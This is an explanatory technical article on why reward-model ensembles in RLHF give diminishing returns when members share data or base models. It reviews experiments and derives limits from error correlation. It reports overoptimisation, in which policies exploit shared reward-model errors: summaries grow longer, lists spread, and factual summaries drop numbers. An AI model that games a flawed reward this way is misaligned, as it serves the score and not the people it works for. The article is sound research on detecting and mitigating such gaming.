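# Diminishing Returns in Reward-Model Ensembles Trained on Redundant Preference Data

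## What is a reward-model ensemble, and what is it meant to add?

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. The number estimates how much people would prefer a given response to a prompt over other responses. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to pick good responses and to train models to write more of them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward-model ensemble is a group of J reward models, called members, that score the same response, together with a rule for merging their scores into one. If the members make different mistakes, merging their scores cancels part of the error. If they all learned from the same comparisons, or from comparisons that repeat a few patterns, they tend to make the same mistakes, and each added member improves the merged score less than the one before.

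### From labelled pairs to scores

Reward models learn from preference data, which consists of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the rule because the model that wrote it received the prompt without the rule. The first poem is labeled "chosen" and the second "rejected". These labels are relative, and Lambert points out that a chosen response need not be right, only better than the rejected one.

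Most reward models turn such labels into scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

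L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over n pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the reward model puts the g-poem two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it puts the g-poem two points behind, the pair adds 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round. The loss ignores how lopsided a preference was. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a 51% preference and a 99% preference enter it as the same hard label.

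Developers use the final scores mainly in two ways. In best-of-K, a language model (the policy) writes K responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training updates the policy's parameters, using the score as the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from this reward for drifting from the original policy. They measure the drift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

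### Why rare errors become expensive

Both methods search for high scores, and a high score can come from a good response or from a mistake in the reward model. With enough searching, the score goes on rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of it. Human labels are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. When the researchers selected responses with the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-K it followed the curve

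R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. Quality on this curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and selection beyond that point does harm. The researchers chose the formula from runs with K up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at K = 60,000.

More preference data raise the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gain grew in line with √(log M), which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that 500-fold range. Each increase in M also added new prompts, so returns diminish even when the new data are not near-copies of the old.

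A reward-model error that is rare in ordinary data can still determine which responses users receive. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. A test on randomly drawn responses would barely detect it. The chance that at least one candidate contains the trick, in which case best-of-K returns it, is 6% at K = 64 and 63% at K = 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the response best-of-K returns sits at quantile u of the reward model's scores with density K·u^(K−1). At K = 64, about half of returned responses therefore come from the top 1% of scores, a region that barely affects an average over the whole test set.

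The damage depends on how the errors are distributed among the highest scores. In the simplest case, the errors are unrelated to true quality. If they also follow a bell curve, Gui and colleagues show that drawing more responses never hurts. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-K does no better than a random pick. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In public pools of 32 responses per prompt, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation.

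Reinforcement learning can make the problem permanent. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes that an error that is rare under the starting policy can become common after training because training keeps favouring outputs that score well. This can happen even if no part of the process represents the flaw.

### How developers build members

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune one base model (the pretrained language model from which a reward model starts) several times on the same data, with a different random seed each time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, usually with five members. The seed changed only the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training pairs.

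Members can also learn from different subsets or resamplings of the preference data, but smaller subsets make weaker members. Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset for that reason. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

Changing the base model takes more compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but their choices differed. On a summarisation task, two of the 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they came from the same pretraining run, and in 40% of cases if they did not. This shows that a new fine-tuning seed changes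 a reward model's choices less than a new base model does. It does not prove that the extra variety is useful, since two models can also differ through noise.

Some ensembles save compute by having several small scoring heads share one base model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, keeps the base model frozen and trains only the heads, so every head lacks whatever the frozen model fails to encode about a response. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes a compromise in which each member also gets a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights inside the shared network. These savings matter because full ensembles take a lot of compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) even calls full ensembles impractical, on the ground that organisations typically train one reward model per domain.

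### How developers combine the scores

The usual rules for combining members' scores are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. These rules can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Hahami and colleagues give the example of a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose the eight give it 2 and the two give it −3, while all ten give a plain, decent response 0.5. The suspect response then ranks higher by the mean (1) and the median (2), but lower by the minimum (−3).

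| Rule | Suspect response | Plain response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.5 | Suspect |
| Median | 2.0 | 0.5 | Suspect |
| Minimum | −3.0 | 0.5 | Plain |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.5 | Plain |

The minimum protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member does not overrate it, but one needlessly harsh member can give a good response a low score. A penalty falls between the mean and the minimum, and its strength can be adjusted. Hahami and colleagues show that the formula −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), where r runs over the members' scores, covers this range. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

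That shortcut can fail badly when the scores are lopsided. At β = 0.25, the full formula gives the suspect response about −2.6, while the shortcut gives −7, far below the lowest score from any member. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. With five members, the relative error of the estimate is about 71%, which is a reason to distrust any fine tuning of the penalty.

All these rules except the mean require scores on a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves it unchanged. Suppose one member gives the two goldfish poems 6 and 4, and another gives them −1 and −3. They agree completely about the pair, since both score the first poem two points higher. But their raw scores differ by seven points on each poem, which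 would look like strong disagreement, and the minimum would always be the second member's score, so the first member would have no effect on it. The mean avoids this problem within a single prompt because the constants shift all responses equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant by adding a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, which pulls the average of each pair of scores towards zero. Both members in the example would then give the poems roughly 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, uses the same correction and warns that practitioners often overlook it. Gao and colleagues instead shifted each reward model so that the original policy's responses scored zero on average. This makes the models comparable overall but doesn't fix the constant for each prompt.

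### Three reasons to want an ensemble

The most obvious reason to use an ensemble is accuracy. When one member overrates a response and the others do not, merging their scores moves the response closer to its correct rank.

Developers also want an ensemble to indicate when its scores are uncertain. For this, the spread of the members' scores matters as much as their average, since a wide spread suggests that the preference data did not determine how to score the response. A training run can penalise or discard responses with a wide spread, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses the spread to choose which responses to compare next. But when members make the same mistake, the spread is narrow and the score looks more reliable than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where optimisation takes the policy.

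The remaining purpose is to represent people who disagree. Human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of pairs, according to the studies that Coste and colleagues cite. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and some from real differences in taste or values. An ensemble can use separate members to represent separate groups of people, and no single true score exists for those members. A gap between two members' scores may then be the information the developer wanted to record, and averaging the scores would destroy it.

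### Shared and member-specific error

Suppose five travellers weigh the same suitcase on a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy, and each misreads the needle slightly, some high and some low. Averaging their readings removes most of the misreading, because it differs from person to person, but the two kilos remain however many people take a reading. A sixth traveller using the same scale adds almost nothing, while a reading from a different scale may well reveal the fault. In a reward-model ensemble, the misreading corresponds to member-specific error, and the two kilos correspond to shared error, the part of the scoring error that all members have in common. What the different scale adds corresponds to independent signal, which is information about what people prefer that the rest of the data do not already supply.

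In symbols, for the case where a single true score q(x, y) exists, member j gives

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + eⱼ(x, y),

where b is the shared error and eⱼ the member's own. The average over J members is q + b + (1/J) Σ eⱼ. The last term tends to shrink as J grows, while b does not contain J at all. The cautious rules do not get rid of b either: if all ten members give a bad response a score of 2, then the mean, the median, the minimum and the penalised mean all equal 2.

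Eisenstein and colleagues found both kinds of error in reward models for a helpful assistant. In one case, a member gave an off-topic reply a positive score, and the ensemble reduced the error. In another, every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Shared errors like this can spread widely during reinforcement learning. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the preference data were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists roughly half the time.

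The members in that experiment came from separate pretraining runs, so different base-model seeds were not enough to prevent the error. But the members shared preference data, an architecture and a pretraining corpus, and the result alone doesn't show which of these made them all favor lists. New comparisons would help if the cause was the preference data, while a different base model would help if it was the architecture or the corpus. Before increasing J, a developer therefore needs to know when another member adds something new.

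## How much does each added member gain in experiments?

Few experiments vary only the number of members, and those that do usually compare just three or four ensemble sizes. Returns diminish even in an ideal ensemble. If all members have equally large and independent errors, averaging J members reduces the error variance to 1/J of a single model's. The second member then removes half of the single model's error variance, the fifth removes 5%, and the ninth to sixteenth together remove about 6%. A curve that flattens at five or eight members therefore does not prove that the members are redundant.

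### Three, four or five members

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that reward ensembles had not helped them, and suspected that the members were too alike because they were all built from one pretrained model. A year later, Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models and got much better results.

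The researchers borrowed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The ensemble members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. In a second version of the dataset, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the members' scores by the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and tested each rule in best-of-K, with K up to 12,500, and in reinforcement learning.

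With five 44-million-parameter members, best-of-K reached a gold score about 30% higher than a single member did on average, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, so win rates are easier to interpret. The gold model preferred the ensemble's response to a single member's 55–57% of the time with clean labels and about 58% with noisy ones. With noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter members, the figure was 71–74%, so the ensemble still helped when its members were stronger.

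The rule for combining members' scores also mattered. With noisy labels, best-of-K still overoptimised at high K under the mean, but not under the minimum or the penalised mean. In reinforcement learning with the smallest members, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single members, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is no measurable gain. The minimum and the penalised mean won 58–59%.

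An ensemble helps partly by reducing the risk of relying on one bad member. In one set of five, the member with the worst validation loss remained reliable under optimisation, while others with better losses were overoptimised. A developer who chose a single member by validation loss could easily have chosen a bad one.

There is much less evidence on ensemble size. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles of three, four and five members. They saw a noticeable gap between three and four, but in most cases very similar results for four and five. From this they predicted diminishing returns beyond five, but did not test a larger ensemble. The reinforcement-learning half of the comparison used only one run per size. Since single members differed so much in how well they held up, the gap between three and four may partly reflect which member was added.

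The gold-model design also hides the problem that matters most for redundant data, which is that an ensemble can learn human annotators' consistent habits from their labels. The experiment defines true quality by the gold model's scores, so if the gold model scored long answers too highly, members that learned to do the same would count as accurate. Only the deliberate mislabellings could count as label errors, and these presumably followed no pattern that all five members could learn.

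### New base models against new seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. The third task was writing news summaries that are factually consistent with the article, and for this they trained the reward models on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

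All the ensembles in the study had five members, so it doesn't measure how the gain changes with ensemble size. It compares ensembles whose members all came from the same pretraining run with ensembles that took one member from each run, using the 25 reward models described earlier. The table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-K beat the policy's ordinary output when the ensemble averaged its members' scores (K = 64 for summaries, 32 for the assistant).

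| Task | Member size | One member | Five, same pretraining run | Five, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Four extra fine-tuning seeds added 1.4 to 2.6 points. Four extra pretraining runs added 2.5 to 5.8 points with the same preference data, architecture and number of members. So at least part of the limit on a seed-only ensemble comes from the shared base model rather than the preference data. The gain requires many more parameters, though. Five 770-million-parameter members have slightly more parameters in total than one 3-billion-parameter model. They did no better than that model on the summaries (85.0%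 against 85.3%), although they beat it by 1.3 points on the assistant task.

A larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the members decided these wins, so it may share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for the largest members with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, as the judge. PaLM 2 also rated single members significantly below ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining runs for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task.

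The limits of ensembles were more visible in reinforcement learning. When the researchers relaxed the KL penalty on a summariser trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, its quality score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with five separately pretrained ones, so the ensemble reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, averaging five members raised the score from 1.73 to 2.36 if they shared a pretraining run and to 2.37 if they did not. Separate pretraining made almost no difference when scores were averaged, though it did help under the other two rules for combining them.

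These runs showed more overoptimisation when PaLM 2 evaluated them than when the evaluator was trained on the ensemble members' own data. An evaluator trained on that data can make the same errors as the ensemble and therefore score its outputs too highly.

Some failures persisted in every kind of ensemble. Summaries doubled in length during training, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and annotators only slightly favoured copying, but optimisation made both tendencies dominant. The assistant's lists, described earlier, varied more across members. Only three of the five members led to as many lists as the ensemble did, so averaging preserved a habit that the other two rewarded less strongly.

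On the factuality task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers whichever member supplied the reward. Ensembles gained little, and using separate pretraining runs hardly helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the members rewarded the same simple strategy, since a short summary has less room for mistakes. These members were trained on labelled sentence pairs, not preference comparisons, so an ensemble can share an error even without redundant preference data.

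### Tests of size from 2026

More recent work has tested larger ensembles, but the word "member" means something different in almost every case.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of policies rather than reward models in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, although each such policy implies a reward. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into equal, non-overlapping parts, trains one policy on each part, and favours responses to which all the policies give a reasonable probability. Going from nine members to ten therefore adds no new data and reduces each member's share of the pairs from a ninth to a tenth.

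The first experiment on ensemble size used a bandit problem, which is a repeated choice among fixed options with uncertain rewards. Of the 20 possible answers, the best had an average reward of 2.9 and the other 19 had an average of 1. PEPO found the best answer at every ensemble size and with all five random seeds, but it needed the least data with three members and more with larger ensembles.

Results were similar for language models. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured how often the trained model beat its starting point on a set of instructions. Three members were enough to keep the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from collapsing during training, and two were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models Zephyr and Mistral. With more than two members, Zephyr and Mistral got worse. The standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points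 on PEPO's best win rates reflect the choice of test instructions but not variation between training runs.

The researchers' theory predicts an optimum of this kind. Their bound on the squared estimation error grows with L²/N, where L is the number of members and N the number of comparisons, so L should be as small as possible. But L must also be large enough for the lowest estimate to be reliably cautious, and a sufficient number is

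L = ⌈(7/2) · log(|X||A|²/δ)⌉

for |X| prompts, |A| possible responses and a failure probability δ. With one prompt, 20 answers and δ = 5%, this comes to 32 members, about ten times the number that worked best in the bandit test. The formula is useful for showing what pulls L up and down, but not for choosing it.

When an ensemble takes the minimum of its members' scores, each extra member makes the rule more cautious as well as better informed, and the added caution has nothing to do with data. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Tests that vary J under the minimum therefore mix the two effects, including the minimum results in the comparison of three, four and five members.

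The largest ensembles come from mathematics and visual reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from there. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attach many small scoring heads to one 8-billion-parameter model and treat each head as an ensemble member. They add the output of a separate fixed, randomly initialised network to each head to keep the heads from converging. Another network estimates which heads to trust for a given step, and a final adjustment shifts weight towards the lower scores.

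On four benchmarks of questions about images, picking the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 56.05% with 10 heads, 56.50% with 20, 56.44% with 50 and 56.57% with 100. An ordinary process reward model with one head reached 54.96%, and the policy without selection reached 51.79%.

These differences are too small to rank the ensemble sizes. In the main experiment, the standard deviation over three training seeds was between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each benchmark. If the four benchmarks vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is about 0.4 points. Two single runs of the same method would then typically differ by about 0.5 points, and two averages of three runs by about 0.3. The 0.45-point difference between 10 and 20 heads is therefore hard to tell from chance, and the 0.07-point difference between 20 and 100 is negligible.

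The test also begins late, since even ideal members with independent errors would have removed 90% of the error variance that averaging can remove by the tenth member. In the same study, how the heads were weighted mattered more than adding heads beyond 20. Removing the trust estimates lowered the average by 0.6 points, and removing the shift towards lower scores lowered it by 0.8.

The members in *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) are again policies, but they learn from task rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, rather than from preferences. They share one language model and differ only in a small set of weights in the final layer. Each member also randomly weights the training examples, so it ignores about 37% of them and counts others more than once. The purpose of the ensemble is exploration. When members disagree about which response is promising, training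 tries more varied responses and is less likely to settle on a poor one early.

Menet and colleagues found that performance rose with the number of members up to eight, then stopped improving. They used 25 random seeds, far more than the other size tests, so the plateau is less likely to be an accident of a few runs. Using sixteen members added only 7.7% to the run time and 16.8% to the peak memory of a single policy, because nearly all the computation happens in the part the members share. This sharing also limits how different the members can become. Their outputs grew more alike when the researchers removed the random weighting of examples. Giving each member more weights of its own made the outputs more varied and improved training.

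### When the members are different models

Ensembles can also gain a lot from just two members. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models for text and images on the same seven preference datasets. One started from Qwen 2.5 VL (7 billion parameters) and the other from InternVL 3 (8 billion). The table shows the accuracy of each model, and of the average of their scores, on five tests, ordered by the gap in accuracy between the two models.

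| Test | Qwen 2.5 VL | InternVL 3 | Mean of both | Change from the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Reward Bench (images) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 83.4 | +3.5 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench (images) | 90.6 | 87.8 | 92.9 | +2.3 |
| Reward Bench (text) | 80.9 | 86.0 | 85.8 | −0.2 |
| Multimodal Reward Bench (images) | 72.6 | 66.7 | 71.5 | −1.1 |
| RM-Bench (text) | 68.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | −0.5 |

On tests where the two models were equally accurate, averaging them gained 3.5 points, so they must have made many different mistakes despite training on the same seven datasets. On tests where one model was at least five points weaker, the average did slightly worse than the better model alone. A second member that makes different mistakes can therefore still not be worth adding if it is too weak on the test.

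The table has no error bars, and some of the differences come from very few items. The published percentages for MM-RLHF-Reward Bench are consistent with a test of 170 pairs, in which case the 2.3-point gain would come from four pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting the members by how well they did on 1,000 examples from the training datasets. Both versions did worse than the plain mean, on images and on text. Accuracy on examples from the training datasets was evidently a poor predictor of which members would do best on the tests.

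Adding a third member, a text-only Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters, raised the average on the two text tests from 80.7 to 82.7 but had no effect on the image tests. The researchers attribute the gain to diversity, but some of it may come from adding a stronger member, because they had also found that text-only models beat multimodal ones on these text tests when both learn from the same text data.

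Qwen 2 VL and Qwen 2.5 VL, a more closely related pair, were also trained on the same data. On VL-Reward Bench, they scored 78.5 and 82.2 separately and 84.4 together, so even two generations of one model family made partly different mistakes.

### What could explain each plateau

Several causes can produce the same flat curve. Members may share errors because they learned from the same data or started from the same base model. New members may be weaker than the existing ones. The test may also leave little room for improvement. For example, the policy limits best-of-K accuracy, because no reward model can pick a correct solution out of 16 if all 16 are wrong.

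| Test | Where gains flatten or reverse | What the members share | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Four to five members | All preference data, the base model | Ordinary 1/J flattening, one reinforcement-learning run per size |
| Barla and colleagues | Two to three members | The base model | Less data for each member, a harsher minimum |
| Qiao and colleagues | No clear gain from 10 to 100 heads | All training data, nearly the whole network | Noise, a ceiling from 16 candidates |
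| Menet and colleagues | Eight members | Nearly the whole network, one pool of responses | Eight may offer enough variety for exploration |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two members, on three of five tests | Seven preference datasets | A weaker second member |

Only Eisenstein and colleagues isolated one of these causes, by changing the pretraining run and holding the rest fixed. Their result suggests that preference data doesn't explain every plateau. So does the experiment with Qwen and InternVL, in which combining the two models helped even though both had learned from the same preference comparisons. PEPO gave its members separate data but also made each member's share smaller, so its decline beyond three members is weak evidence about redundancy.

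These experiments show that gains often become small somewhere between three and twenty members. None of them varied how repetitive the preference data were while keeping the number of comparisons, the base model and the size of the ensemble fixed, so they don't measure how much of this is due to redundant data.

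## Why does averaging correlated members reach a limit?

Suppose all members have the same error variance and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The error variance of their average then levels off as members are added, at a value that depends only on a single member's error variance and ρ.

### The variance of the mean error

In the notation introduced earlier, member j's score is the true quality q plus a shared error b plus a member-specific error eⱼ. Let σ² be the variance of a member's total error, b + eⱼ, across responses. (Here σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Suppose that b and all the eⱼ are independent of each other and that every eⱼ has the same variance. Two members' errors then have only b in common, so the covariance between them is the variance of b, and their correlation is

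ρ = Var(b) / σ².

The error correlation ρ is therefore the proportion of error variance that the members share. At ρ = 0.4, 40% of the variance is shared and 60% is specific to each member.

The mean of J scores has the error b + (1/J) Σ eⱼ. The first term keeps its variance of ρσ² whatever J is. In the second term, the sum of J independent errors has variance J(1 − ρ)σ², and dividing a sum by J divides its variance by J², which leaves (1 − ρ)σ²/J. Together this gives

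Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

The formula holds even when the errors don't split this neatly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive it by counting terms. The variance of a sum of J errors contains J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the same result, with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs of members. Any error that is the same for every response to a prompt can be left out because it doesn't affect which response scores highest.

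Going from J − 1 members to J lowers the variance of the average by (1 − ρ)σ²/(J(J − 1)). A higher correlation ρ shrinks every reduction by the same factor, so the variance flattens at the same number of members whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, but at a higher value when ρ is higher.

### The effective number of members

J independent members would have a mean error with variance σ²/J. The effective number of members is the J that would give the variance of the actual, correlated ensemble:

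J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.4, no number of members is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The result is much older than reward models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and noted that the upper limit on this number tends to be low. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit of 1/ρ for indistinguishable human forecasters.

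A large ensemble can also look more reliable than it is. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) separates an evaluator's lasting biases from the random noise in each judgement. Averaging twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. But if their noise is independent, averaging reduces it to 29% of a single evaluator's. The ensemble's scores are then much steadier than one evaluator's but almost as biased.

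Shared error can come from the data or from the model that learns from them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured both in a simpler setting. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. Every memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount that no reader could detect, and the model made further errors when it combined the memo's figures. The memo accounted for about 33% of the error variance and the model's reading for the other 67%, but repeated readings of the same memo often contained the same mistake, with a correlation of 0.72.

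The total error correlation was therefore about 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.72 = 0.81, so averaging any number of readings could be no more accurate than averaging 1.2 independent ones. If the reading errors had been independent, the limit would have been 3, and exceeding that would have required more memos. In a reward-model ensemble, the preference data correspond to the memo and the base model to the reader.

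Bara also tested a system that ignored the correlation. It treated all the readings as independent and calculated a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings, each from a separate memo, the figure was 93%, so using more readings did no harm when each one added new evidence.

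### How often the ensemble ranks a pair correctly

Variance is easier to interpret when converted into accuracy. If one response is truly one point better than another, and a single member's error in estimating the gap between their scores follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the member ranks the pair correctly unless its error exceeds one point in the wrong direction. The chance of a correct ranking is Φ(1/√variance), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With ρ = 0.4, the formula gives the following results.

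| Members | Error variance | Correct ranking | Correct ranking if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 92% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 93% | 99.9% |
| No limit | 0.40 | 94% | 100% |

The first four extra members add almost eight percentage points of accuracy. The next five add little more than one point, and all further members combined also add little more than one. Ten independent members would get about one pair in 1,300 wrong, while even an unlimited number of correlated members would get one in 18 wrong.

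Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive the same limit for a pool of language models and reward models that choose between two answers. They measure how strongly each model favours the correct answer, and assume that this quantity follows a joint bell curve across questions, with an average of 1 and variance σ² for every model and the same correlation η for every pair. If the pool always chooses the answer it favours, its accuracy approaches

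Φ(√(1/(ησ²)))

as the pool grows. With η = 0.4 and σ² = 1, this is the 94% in the table. With η = 0, accuracy would approach 100%.

### Why a better combining rule does not remove the limit

The mean is only one way to combine scores, and a cleverer rule might seem able to get past its limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, rule this out for members that vote on whether a statement is true. They calculate the error of the best possible rule, which knows exactly how the members' errors depend on each other and always chooses the more probable answer. For an unlimited number of members with accuracy α, the error rate is still

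Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

When members are right 84% of the time and ρ = 0.4, this comes to 5.7%, the same error that remained in the last example after averaging an unlimited number of scores.

In this model, a member errs whenever a hidden variable falls below a threshold. Part of this variable is shared by all members and reflects how misleading the question is, and the rest is specific to each member. With an unlimited number of votes, the individual parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong exactly when the shared part alone is below the threshold. The votes then look the same as votes on a question where the majority is right. No rule can distinguish the two cases from the votes, so no rule can do better than following the majority.

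The theorem assumes that true and false statements are equally common, that the hidden variables follow a joint normal distribution, and that all members have the same accuracy, above 50%, and the same positive correlation with each other. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the hidden variables, which can be much higher than the correlation in whether members answer correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the first averaged 0.78 and the second 0.53 for the same 67 models on the same mathematics problems. Using 0.53 in the formula would make the limit look much less severe than it is.

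Turkmen and colleagues also tested 12 language models on true-or-false versions of medical exam questions. The most accurate model was wrong about 17% of the time. The best ensembles had five models and were wrong 16.3% of the time, an improvement of less than one percentage point. Larger ensembles did worse, partly because the researchers estimated the best answer for every possible pattern of votes. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which rarely or never occurred in the data.

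The average correlation between these models was 0.55. If all of them had been as accurate as the best one, the formula would have allowed an error rate of about 10%. The other four models in the ensemble were right only 73–82% of the time, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

### What search does to the remaining error

The accuracy figures so far are for comparisons between two given responses. Best-of-K picks the highest-scoring of many responses, which favours overrated ones. If 32 responses are equally good, the winner is the one that the ensemble overrates most. If they differ in quality, the winner's score is still too high on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

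If quality and error are unrelated and both follow bell curves, the winner's lead over the average response divides between the two in proportion to their variances. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this relation for automated systems that keep the best of several proposed changes. The table shows what best-of-32 returns on average, in points above the average candidate. It assumes that true quality has variance 1 across the candidates, that a member's error on a single response also has variance 1, and that ρ is again 0.4.

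| Members | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 1.68 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 2.45 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| 10, independent | 2.17 | 1.97 | 0.20 |

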